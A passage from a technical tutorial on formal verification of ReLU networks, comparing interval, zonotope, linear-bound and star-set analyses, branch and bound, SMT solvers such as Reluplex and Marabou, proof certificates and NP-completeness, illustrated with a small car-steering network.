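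A verifier can handle an unstable ReLU in two ways. The exact method cuts the star in two where the neuron's input is 0, sets the neuron to 0 in the negative part, and leaves the positive part unchanged. In the car network, the first neuron splits the readings into those with s ≥ 0 and those with s ≤ 0. The second neuron receives −s, whose sign is now known in both parts, so no further cut is needed. This produces two stars, and f equals s on both.

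This works for any ReLU network. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that if the inputs form a union of polyhedra (regions with flat sides), so do the outputs. But as Antal and colleagues point out, the number of stars can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

The approximate method keeps a single star. It gives the neuron's output a new variable and adds the three sides of the triangle as constraints. Because it keeps both lower bounds, the result is at least as tight as DeepPoly's when the neurons' bounds are the same. However, the verifier has to solve many linear programs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) estimates that finding every range in one layer of size 224 × 224 × 32 would take about 10 hours, at a hundredth of a second per program.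 Its method first calculates rough ranges quickly and solves linear programs only where those ranges are inconclusive.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a third option in the NNV verifier, the relaxed star, which has a parameter that sets how much looser it may be than the approximate star. The exact, approximate and relaxed stars are all sound, but only the exact star is complete.

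Here are the results of one pass of each method on the two small networks:

| Method | f (true range −9.75 to 9.75) | g (true range 0 to 9.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −9.75 to 9.75 | 0 to 19.5 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ rule) | −14.625 to 14.625 | 0 to 9.75 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly rule) | −9.75 to 9.75 | 0 to 9.75 |
| Approximate star | −9.75 to 9.75 | 0 to 9.75 |

### Testing the output region

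Once the verifier has an output region, it compares that region with the postcondition. The simplest postcondition is a single linear inequality, such as f ≤ 10 or "the score for dog is higher than the score for cat". The outputs that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The verifier calculates the largest value of the relevant expression over the region and checks that it is within the limit.

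To prove that one output is always larger than another, a verifier should bound their difference rather than compare their separate ranges. In the DeepPoly example, the first output should always be larger than the second, but their calculated ranges are 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, which overlap, so comparing them can't prove it. The first output is x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and the second is x₁₀, where x₉ and x₁₀ are neurons in the last hidden layer. The difference between the outputs is x₉ + 1, and x₉ is never negative, so the first output is always larger by at least 1.

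A verifier can test each part of a conjunction, such as robustness, separately, because "A and B" holds throughout a region exactly when A holds throughout it and B holds throughout it.

Disjunctions are harder. Suppose that a network labels what is in front of a vehicle, and that for a single input x between −1 and 1 the scores are

car: x, truck: −x, clear road: −0.5.

The requirement is that car or truck scores higher than clear road. This is always true, since x and −x can't both be negative. But car scores lower than clear road at x = −1, and truck does at x = 1. A verifier that checks separately whether car always scores higher than clear road across the region, and whether truck always does, finds that neither is true and returns "unknown". Calculating the region more precisely would not help, because there is no ReLU here and the region is already exact.

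The verifier can look for a counterexample inside the region, which would need both x ≤ −0.5 and −x ≤ −0.5. With a star set, it adds both inequalities to the set's constraints and finds that they have no solution, which proves the property. This fails with a box, which lets car and truck vary independently between −1 and 1 and so includes the impossible case where both are −1.

Another solution is to split the inputs at x = 0. The car score is at least 0 for x ≥ 0, and the truck score is at least 0 for x ≤ 0, so even interval analysis can prove the property on each half. We can also turn the disjunction into a single inequality, max(car, truck) > −0.5. The maximum then has to become part of the network and is not easy to analyse precisely, as we'll see below.

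A query negates the property to be proved, so each "and" in the property becomes "or" in the query, and each "or" becomes "and". A robustness query joins its output constraints by "or", which is easy for region-based analysis to handle. Queries that join several output constraints by "and", like the one for the car and the truck, are hard for it.

### Input regions that are not boxes

A precondition need not give separate bounds for each input. In the previous section, the sum and difference of two quantities a₀ and a₁ formed a tilted square of inputs, which a zonotope describes exactly. With a₀ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and a₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, the inputs are

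x₀ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and x₁ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂.

Zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, so they can't describe, say, a triangle. Stars can, because they accept any list of linear inequalities.

A tighter input region can greatly lower the upper bound on the output. Suppose the car can move at most 1 unit between readings, so |x − y| ≤ 1. Then y − 2x = (y − x) − x is at most 1 + 3.25 = 4.25. A star set includes the new constraint and gives 4.25 as the upper bound on f, while an analysis that starts from the box of readings still gives 9.75.

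Some input sets have curved boundaries or no simple description. Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to prove that a network still recognises a digit when the picture is rotated by any angle up to some limit. A single region around all the rotated pictures was too loose for a proof, so they divided the angles into small ranges and proved the property for each range.

Abu Zaid and colleagues wanted to restrict verification to realistic pictures, which nobody can describe with inequalities on pixels. They trained a second network to turn simple random numbers into pictures, and designed it so that the most typical pictures come from a flat-sided region of its input space. A verifier can carry that region through this network and then through the one being verified.

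### What relaxations can and cannot prove

A relaxation is a simpler region or pair of bounds that encloses what a neuron does, such as DeepZ's band or the triangle. Several theorems from researchers at ETH Zurich prove limits on relaxations. They are easy to misquote because some apply to every network that computes a certain function, while others show only that the method fails on at least one network.

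Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered a classifier with one input and three data points. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label, and 0 has a positive label. Neighbourhoods around these points meet at distance 1, so ideally the network would be robust at every distance below 1. A network with one hidden layer can achieve this. But they prove that for every ReLU network, whatever its size or layout, there is some distance below 1 at which interval analysis cannot prove robustness.

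Such a network must output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the label changes. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, then interval analysis of some interval strictly between them gives a range that includes that output. So the calculated range for some interval inside the positive region includes 0, and the proof of robustness fails there.

Some network is still provably robust at a distance of 0.9, though it may be large and training may never find it. This follows from an earlier theorem that Baader and colleagues cite. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that interval analysis is correct to within that margin on every box.

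For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger result. They place points 2 apart with alternating labels and ask for provable robustness at distance α, where α is at most 1. If there are at least 2/α + 5 points (with 2/α rounded up), no network of this kind can provide it. When α is 0.5, nine points are enough to make it impossible.

The paper offers these theorems as an explanation for the gap between ordinary accuracy and provably robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best networks at the time classified over 95% of pictures correctly, but the best provably robust accuracy was about 60%. The theorems support this explanation only loosely, because the three-point result concerns distances right up to the decision boundary and the stronger result does not cover deep networks.

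Baader and colleagues asked the same kind of question about tighter relaxations. They call an analysis precise for a network if it gives the exact output range on every box of inputs. The functions they study are continuous and made of finitely many linear pieces, like those ReLU networks compute. For functions of one input, they found the following:

- For any function that only rises or only falls, there is a ReLU network that intervals analyse precisely.
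- For convex functions such as |x|, intervals are not enough in general, but linear bounds and the triangle are.
- A relaxation that treats all the neurons of a layer together can handle every such function with a single hidden layer.

Baader and colleagues proved that, with two inputs, no finite ReLU network computes even max(x, y) in a way that the triangle relaxation analyses precisely. Since the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron, the same applies to every other relaxation that treats neurons one at a time.

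The usual network for the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the upper side of the triangle is 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. The upper bound on the output is therefore 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the true maximum is 1. By the theorem, every network that computes the maximum has this kind of error on some box. This is because, close to some point on the line x = y, all the neurons that switch do so on that line. There, the network is at least as hard to analyse as a single ReLU of x − y plus a linear term, and the only network of that form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y).

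*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies relaxations that treat several neurons together. These relaxations can bound the maximum exactly. The single-neuron triangle relaxation ignores the value of y when it bounds ReLU(x − y). A multi-neuron relaxation can add the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the output, y + ReLU(x − y), is at most y + (1 − y) = 1.

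But these relaxations have limits too. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the first hidden layer has two neurons with values u₁ and u₂. The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over these pairs is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. So even the best convex region for each layer gives a lower bound of at most 0.

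Their theorems generalise this example. For any set of inputs with flat sides and any size of error, there is a ReLU network on which the best layer-by-layer convex relaxation is wrong by at least that much. This also holds for relaxations that cover several layers at once, as long as they cover no more than a fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%. The proof inserts layers that pass their input through unchanged, which separates the two halves of the network so that the relaxation can't cover both at once.

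Unlike the theorem about the maximum, these results depend on how the network is built. Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. But constructing it requires knowing the exact output range in advance, so the construction is not useful as a verification method.

All of these theorems concern exact ranges, but a looser bound is often enough for a proof. The triangle's upper bound of 1.5 is half a unit above the true maximum, yet it still proves that the maximum is below 2.

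### Branch and bound

When a single pass is inconclusive, a verifier can use branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. In each, that ReLU is linear and adds no further error. The verifier bounds both subproblems and splits again any that are still inconclusive.

For the maximum of two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, splitting once on whether x ≥ y lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to the exact value, 1. If x ≥ y, then ReLU(x − y) = x − y and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ y, the output is y, which is also at most 1.

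A network has a finite number of ReLUs, so the splitting must end. Once every neuron in a subproblem has a known sign, the network is a single linear formula there. A linear program then finds the exact largest output and an input that produces it. If that output is within the limit, the verifier has proved the property for that subproblem; otherwise, the input is a genuine counterexample. The method is therefore complete for the kind of property in this section, given exact arithmetic and enough time.

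Albarghouthi notes that the literature also calls constraint-based methods "complete verification" and abstraction-based methods "approximate verification". The label "approximate" fits a single pass of region-based analysis but not the whole approach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes both PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, and nnenum, which uses star sets, as complete for ReLU networks.

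The bounds inside each subproblem must be exact for linear formulas, and interval bounds are not. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1 always outputs 0, but interval analysis gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting on neurons can't narrow this range because no neuron is unstable. Splitting the input interval into pieces of width w narrows the range to −w to w on each piece, so 100 equal pieces are enough to prove that the output is at most 0.01, but no finite number can prove that it is at most 0.

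Splitting the inputs works well if there are only a few. With 784 pixels, cutting each range in half once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks, while CORA, another zonotope-based tool, does both at the same time. NNV's 2025 version instead tried a series of star methods, starting with relaxed stars, moving on to tighter approximations if those failed, and using exact stars last, where possible.

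The running time depends on how many splits the verifier needs. With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ subproblems, so it matters which neuron the verifier splits first. It can also save work by using each split to tighten the bounds elsewhere. In the car network, the assumption y − 2x ≥ 0 fixes the sign of the second neuron's input as well as the first's. α,β-CROWN builds such constraints into its bound calculation, which is what the β in its name refers to.

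Better relaxations also reduce the number of subproblems. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more subproblems than a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. But each subproblem takes longer to solve, so the verifier may not finish sooner.

The guarantee that splitting ends depends on the activation functions being made of linear pieces. Antal and colleagues extended the exact star method to several other such functions, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. A smooth activation such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, is still curved on every piece after a split, so more splitting tightens the bounds but may never make them exact.

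## Solving the query as a logical formula

An SMT-based verifier puts the network and the query into one list of constraints, then searches for numbers that satisfy all of them.

### The formula

Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that a neural network without its activation functions is a set of linear equations. Linear programming handles these easily, so only the activation functions need additional methods.

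Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for the weighted sum it receives and one for the value it passes on. In the car network, let z₁ and z₂ be the sums, h₁ and h₂ the values after ReLU, and o the output. The network becomes

z₁ = y − 2x, z₂ = 2x − y, o = h₁ − h₂,

h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂).

The first three constraints are linear. Each ReLU constraint is a choice between two linear cases: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

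The query adds more constraints on the same variables. The car's property, |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25, gives two queries, one for each end of the range. The first adds

−3.25 ≤ x ≤ 3.25, −3.25 ≤ y ≤ 3.25, o + 2x − y ≥ 1.25.

The last inequality contains both inputs and the output. Reluplex handles it by introducing a new variable t = o + 2x − y with a lower bound of 1.25. The equation for t has the same form as the equation for o, and the search applies the same rules to both. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), simply numbers the variables from 0. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou as the first verifier for Vehicle because it could solve inequalities of this kind.

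### The search

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure. The solver first runs a linear program on the linear constraints, which include simple consequences of ReLU such as h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. If these constraints contradict one another, the query is unsatisfiable. If the solution also satisfies every ReLU constraint, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver picks a ReLU, splits the problem into that ReLU's two cases, and repeats the procedure on each.

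For the car's first query, the linear program has the solution x = y = 0, h₁ = 1.25, h₂ = 0 and o = 1.25. This is not a counterexample, because z₁ is 0 and ReLU(0) is not 1.25. The solver therefore splits on the first neuron:

- If y − 2x ≥ 0, then h₁ = y − 2x. The second neuron receives 2x − y, which is at most 0, so h₂ = 0. The output is y − 2x, and the condition o + 2x − y ≥ 1.25 becomes 0 ≥ 1.25.
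- If y − 2x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2x − y. The output is again y − 2x, and the condition again becomes 0 ≥ 1.25.

Both cases are impossible, so one split is enough to show that the query is unsatisfiable. The second query needs the same split, and both cases lead to the contradiction 0 ≤ −1.25. Together, the two results prove the property.

With hundreds of neurons, the solver has to avoid splitting on most of them. Reluplex does this by trying to repair a solution before it splits. The simplex algorithm keeps a trial value for every variable and adjusts those that break a constraint, and Katz and colleagues added rules for adjusting values that break a ReLU. They illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All the values start at 0. The algorithm raises the output to 0.5, then raises the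 first neuron's value, that neuron's sum and the input to 0.5 in turn. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution, found without splitting. In their experiments, Reluplex split on a neuron only after five repairs to it had failed.

Marabou now uses a different procedure by default. It measures how far the current values are from satisfying the ReLU constraints, adds up these violations, and tries to reduce the total to 0. When it has to split, it chooses the constraint with the largest estimated effect on the total.

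As in branch and bound, solvers use each split to tighten the bounds on other variables. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the neurons, tighter bounds settled the rest. Marabou also runs a region-based analysis, by default DeepPoly, each time the search reaches a new case.

A contradiction can also rule out other parts of the search. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it undoes the eighth, seventh and sixth together, since changing them could not remove the contradiction. PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a verifier built on Marabou, also records which splits caused the contradiction. If a contradiction depends only on neuron 3 being positive and neuron 5 being negative, PICID never tries that pair again, whatever the states of the other neurons. This technique, called clause learning,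 has long been standard in solvers for pure logic problems.

General-purpose SMT solvers accept the same formula, but they treat each ReLU as an ordinary "or" and tend to work through the combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues gave several solvers eight simple satisfiable queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. More recently, CVC5, the successor to CVC4, solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours in preliminary tests by PICID's developers.

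### What a query can contain

In principle, this method can decide any combination of linear constraints, joined by "and" and "or", on the inputs, outputs and hidden neurons. The solver can split an "or" in the query into cases, just as it does with a ReLU.

Marabou 2.0 comes close to this in practice. Its programming interface accepts arbitrary linear constraints, and a query can include several networks. To require that a hidden neuron is active, for instance, the user sets the lower bound of its sum to 0. Marabou also accepts several kinds of nonlinear constraint:

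| Constraint | How Marabou 2.0 handles it | Can it produce a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, "or" | Exactly, by splitting into cases | Yes |
| Rounding, clipping to a range | Exactly, by splitting into cases | No |
| Sigmoid, tanh, softmax, product of two variables | Through approximations | No |

A user could put both ends of the car's property into one query by using "or" or the absolute value. Vehicle produced two Marabou queries because each one was a plain list of inequalities.

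PICID doesn't support "or" in queries yet, so its developers had to split each robustness query about handwritten digits into nine, one for each wrong label. Another option is to build the "or" into the network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) does this for the condition that output y₂ is larger than y₁ or larger than y₃. It adds two neurons, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and an output equal to their sum, which is positive exactly when at least one of the two comparisons is true.

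Marabou's internal form has no strict inequalities (< or >), so every linear constraint is an equation or a bound with ≤ or ≥. Katz and colleagues note that extended versions of simplex can handle strict inequalities, but they left these extensions out of their description of Reluplex. The car's queries don't need strict inequalities, but the earlier cruise-control query does because it requires an acceleration below −3 or above 1.

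A user can replace > with ≥ in such a query without risking a false proof. Every solution to the original query also satisfies the new one, so if the new query is unsatisfiable, the original is too. However, the solver might then report an acceleration of exactly 1 as a counterexample, even though the property allows it.

This replacement doesn't work if the property is an equation. Suppose we want to prove that the car network's output always equals y − 2x. The negation is that the output is smaller or larger than y − 2x. If we replace < and > with ≤ and ≥, every input satisfies the query, so we have to prove something slightly weaker, for example that the output and y − 2x never differ by 0.001 or more.

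A small margin also helps with hidden neurons. To prove that the car network's two neurons are never both positive, we would ask for a solution with z₁ > 0 and z₂ > 0. Replacing > with ≥ allows the useless solution x = y = 0. If we instead require z₁ ≥ 0.001 and z₂ ≥ 0.001, the solver can add the two inequalities and use z₁ + z₂ = 0 to get the contradiction 0 ≥ 0.002 without any splits. This proof doesn't cover the case where z₁ and z₂ are both positive but at least one is below 0.001.

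### NP-completeness

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a satisfiable query always has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as a large family of difficult problems. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in Katz and colleagues' proofs of both claims.

For the first part, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the evidence, since anyone can check it by running it through the network. But they did not rule out queries whose counterexamples all have an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on. Once the sides are fixed, only a linear program remains, which a computer can solve in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). A standard result about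 linear programs then implies that if any counterexample exists, one of reasonable length does too.

Sälzer and Lange state their theorem for separate constraints on inputs and outputs, but the same argument covers linear constraints that relate the two. The constraint o + 2x − y ≥ 1.25 adds one inequality to the linear program, so allowing such constraints does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

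The second part of the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "A or B or C" and want to know whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. For "not A", we use 1 − x₁ in place of x₁. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, and the query asks whether the total can equal the number of clauses.

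Inputs can also be fractions, which creates a problem. If all three are 1/3, the expression above is 1 although none of them is true. Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to force every input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these neurons also allow other values. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2 with two ReLUs, and the query requires the result to be 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

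They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the query only bounds each variable separately. Restricting the property language to such bounds would therefore not make verification easy. Limiting the number of ReLUs does help. A network with at most ten ReLUs, for example, requires solving at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear programs, however many linear neurons it has.

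The problem itself is NP-complete, so the result applies to every complete verifier, including region-based ones that use branch and bound. But we can't tell from the theorem which queries will be slow, and the networks in its proof are very different from trained controllers. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, but Reluplex used only about 1.5 million splits in total to prove the property about distant aircraft for 41 ACAS Xu networks.

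Solving time also depends heavily on the size of the input region. For one ACAS Xu network and one starting input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, it took about four hours.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but accepting a verdict of "unsatisfiable" normally means trusting the solver. Solvers are large programs that may have bugs, and most use floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues regularly measured Reluplex's rounding error and corrected it if it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible. Instead, the solver can output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

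The proof lists the splits from the solver's search and, for each final case, gives one multiplier for each linear equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the variables' bounds make the resulting equation impossible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory.

The car's first query shows how little the checker has to do. Let e₁ = h₁ − z₁ and e₂ = h₂ − z₂, the amounts by which ReLU raises each neuron's sum. Neither can be negative. Adding and subtracting the network's equations gives two expressions for t, the quantity that should be at least 1.25:

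t = e₁ − h₂ and t = h₁ − e₂.

If z₁ ≥ 0, then e₁ = 0. Since h₂ is never negative, the first expression gives t ≤ 0. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, and the second expression gives t ≤ 0. Both cases contradict t ≥ 1.25.

The second query, t ≤ −1.25, needs one more kind of step. If z₁ ≥ 0, the first expression gives t = −h₂, so the proof has to show that h₂ = 0. The linear equations give only z₂ = −z₁ ≤ 0, and h₂ = 0 then follows from the definition of ReLU. The proof records this step as a lemma, with its own multipliers and the ReLU rule it uses. The case z₁ ≤ 0 needs a similar lemma, that e₂ = 0.

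Checking a single case takes little time. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows in proportion to the size of the constraints and multipliers, even with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction in d dimensions never needs more than d + 1 constraints.

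The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, and these proofs contained more than 1.46 million final cases in total. Solvers also record many unnecessary lemmas. Isac and colleagues worked backwards from each contradiction and deleted the lemmas it did not depend on. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the solver's running time.

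The checker has to be trustworthy too. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it shares a weakness with the solver. Researchers have since built a formally verified checker, but it is limited to small networks because it doesn't support some basic optimisations that solvers use.

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and an independent program called Carcara checks them with exact arithmetic. Carcara is not formally verified, but it is much smaller than PICID and its developers did not write it for neural networks.

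Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four sets of competition benchmarks, and more than 99% of the checks that finished confirmed the proof. The failures are good evidence that checking is worthwhile. Carcara rejected two proofs outright. In another case, PICID wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" for a query that has a counterexample, but the proof marked the steps that PICID could not justify as a gap, so a user could see that the verdict was not fully proved.

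Checking a proof can take longer than solving the query. When PICID ran in parallel on the ACAS Xu networks, it took about 10 minutes on average to show that a query was unsatisfiable, and Carcara took about 17 minutes to check the proof. Carcara ran out of time or memory on 11 of the 110 proofs. PICID also leaves out the region-based bounds that make verifiers such as NeuralSAT faster, because their results are harder to prove.

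PICID simplifies the network and query first, and its proofs start from the simplified formula. Even a fully checked proof therefore doesn't cover the simplification or the reading of the network file, and an error in either could give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

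## Linear relations between inputs and outputs

In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou for Vehicle because, they wrote, region-based solvers can only reason about how regions of inputs map to regions of outputs, so they "are unable to solve inequalities that involve both input and output variables". The car's property, |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25, is one such inequality.

Their claim is true of verifiers that check only the output region they compute, but false of most region-based methods, as a small change to the network shows.

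### Why the output range is not enough

The two-neuron car network always outputs y − 2x, so its output lies between −9.75 and 9.75. If the controller were wired backwards, it would output 2x − y, which has the same range, but it would double the car's drift instead of cancelling it.

The correct controller satisfies the property because f + 2x − y is always 0. The backwards one violates it because the same expression equals 4x − 2y, which reaches 19.5 at x = 3.25 and y = −3.25, more than fifteen times the limit. No test of the output range can distinguish the two controllers, even if the range is exact.

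A verifier therefore can't prove the property if it discards the inputs before checking the postcondition, as many tools did in 2022. But the inputs are still available while the verifier propagates the region through the network, so it could use them.

### Turning the relation into an output

The usual solution is to make the network compute the quantity in the property. As in the derivation of the car's property, let

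r(x, y) = f(x, y) + 2x − y.

The property is then −1.25 < r < 1.25, which has separate bounds on inputs and outputs and which almost every verifier accepts.

Computing r requires x and y at the network's last layer, so a skip connection carries them past the hidden layers unchanged. A new linear layer then computes r = f + 2x − y. For readings x = 2 and y = 1, the original network outputs f = −3, so the added output is r = −3 + 4 − 1 = 0.

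The same method works for any linear relation. For f(x) ≤ 2x + 1, the added output is f(x) − 2x, and the property is that this output never exceeds 1. If a specification has several such inequalities, each gets its own added output.

Adding an output that computes a linear combination of the network's inputs and outputs introduces no activation functions, so branch and bound has no new cases to split. A verifier that is complete for bounds on a single output is also complete for linear input-output relations when they are written as bounds on the added output.

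Some tools accept only layered networks without skip connections. For these, an extra neuron in each hidden layer can pass x to the next layer. The neuron can compute ReLU(x + 3.25), which always equals x + 3.25 because x is never below −3.25, and the last layer can subtract the 3.25. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, but it adds two unstable neurons, each of which makes the bounds looser.

The idea of changing the network to suit the verifier predates the 2022 claim. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes DNNF, a tool that converts properties into robustness problems. Its developers say this lets it handle direct relations between inputs and outputs, such as y > x. But DNNF only searches for counterexamples, so it could accept such a property as input but never prove it.

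### What each abstract domain proves

With the added output, a user can express the property in almost any tool, but whether the tool can prove it depends on the abstract domain.

Interval analysis bounds both f and 2x − y between −9.75 and 9.75. Adding the two ranges gives −19.5 to 19.5 for r, although r is always 0. The range is too wide because interval analysis doesn't keep the relation between f and 2x − y, which are always opposites. For the backwards controller, it gives the same range for r, and there the range is exact. So even with the added output, one pass of interval analysis cannot distinguish the two controllers.

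Cutting the inputs into smaller boxes narrows the range calculated for r. Suppose x and y each span a width w in every box. Then y − 2x spans 3w. If the neurons' signs are fixed, the calculated ranges of f and of 2x − y also span 3w each. Their sum spans 6w, so r lies between −3w and 3w. The bounds on r are the same in boxes where the neurons can have either sign.

With n pieces per input, w = 6.5/n and the bound on r is 19.5/n. This has to be below 1.25, so n must be at least 16:

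- 15 pieces per input give 19.5/15 = 1.3, which is too large.
- 16 pieces per input give 19.5/16 ≈ 1.22, which proves the property with 16 × 16 = 256 boxes.

All boxes of the same size have the same error, so a verifier that repeatedly halves only the boxes that still fail also ends up with 256 boxes.

**Zonotopes.** Write s for y − 2x. The zonotope analysis of the car network gave

f = s + 2.4375(ε₃ − ε₄),

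where ε₃ and ε₄ are the noise terms that cover the errors of the two ReLUs. The skip connection contributes 2x − y, which is −s. The zonotope describes x and y with the same noise terms throughout, so s cancels:

r = 2.4375(ε₃ − ε₄), which lies between −4.875 and 4.875.

This is four times as tight as the interval result, but still too loose for a proof. The remaining error comes entirely from the ReLUs.

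Splitting the inputs is much more effective here. If s ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u within a box, the bound on r is −ul/(u − l). If s can't change sign in a box, r is exactly 0 there. With a 3 × 3 grid, s ranges from −3.25 to 3.25 in the middle box, and the bound is 1.625. With a 4 × 4 grid, the bound is 0 in twelve boxes and about 1.08 in the other four, which is enough to prove the property.

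A verifier that splits in half only the boxes it hasn't yet verified needs just eight boxes, if the splits are well chosen. Splitting helps only near the line y = 2x, where the neurons switch.

**Linear bounds.** The result depends on the slopes. The first neuron is at most 0.5s + 4.875. The second receives −s, so it is at least −αs for any α between 0 and 1. Therefore

r ≤ 0.5s + 4.875 + αs − s = (α − 0.5)s + 4.875.

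If α = 0.5, the s term drops out and the upper bound is 4.875, as with the zonotope. DeepPoly's fixed rule sets α to 0 here, so the upper bound is −0.5s + 4.875, which can be as large as 9.75. The lower bounds mirror the upper ones. The fixed rule doesn't depend on which quantity the user wants to bound. A verifier that tunes its slopes for the final bound, as α,β-CROWN does, can find α = 0.5.

A verifier can split on the sign of the first neuron's input, s, instead of splitting the input region, as the SMT solver did for the same property. For either sign, the network's output is exactly s, so r = s − s = 0.

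One split therefore gives the exact answer with zonotopes, linear bounds or star sets. Intervals still fail because they treat s and −s as independent, so the tightest bounds they give on r are −9.75 and 9.75.

| Method | Bounds on r in one pass | Even grid needed | Bounds on r after one split on a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −19.5 to 19.5 | 16 × 16 = 256 boxes | −9.75 to 9.75 at best |
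| Linear bounds, DeepPoly's fixed slopes | −9.75 to 9.75 | 6 × 6 = 36 boxes | exactly 0 |
| Linear bounds, tuned slopes | −4.875 to 4.875 | 4 × 4 = 16 boxes | exactly 0 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ rule) | −4.875 to 4.875 | 4 × 4 = 16 boxes | exactly 0 |
| Approximate star | −4.875 to 4.875 | 4 × 4 = 16 boxes | exactly 0 |

The margin in the property also matters. Intervals cannot prove that r is exactly 0, because their bound of 19.5/n is above 0 for every n. The other methods in the table prove it after one split on a neuron.

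A trained network's weights would cancel the drift only approximately, so a small remainder would be left even after the verifier had fixed every neuron's sign. A network with thousands of unstable neurons would also have thousands of error terms instead of the two here.

### How the grid grows with the number of inputs

Two inputs make splitting look cheap. In general, n pieces per input give nᵈ boxes for d inputs:

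| Number of inputs | 16 pieces each | 4 pieces each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 10 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,048,576 |

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. A million boxes is feasible for networks that small, but a trillion is not.

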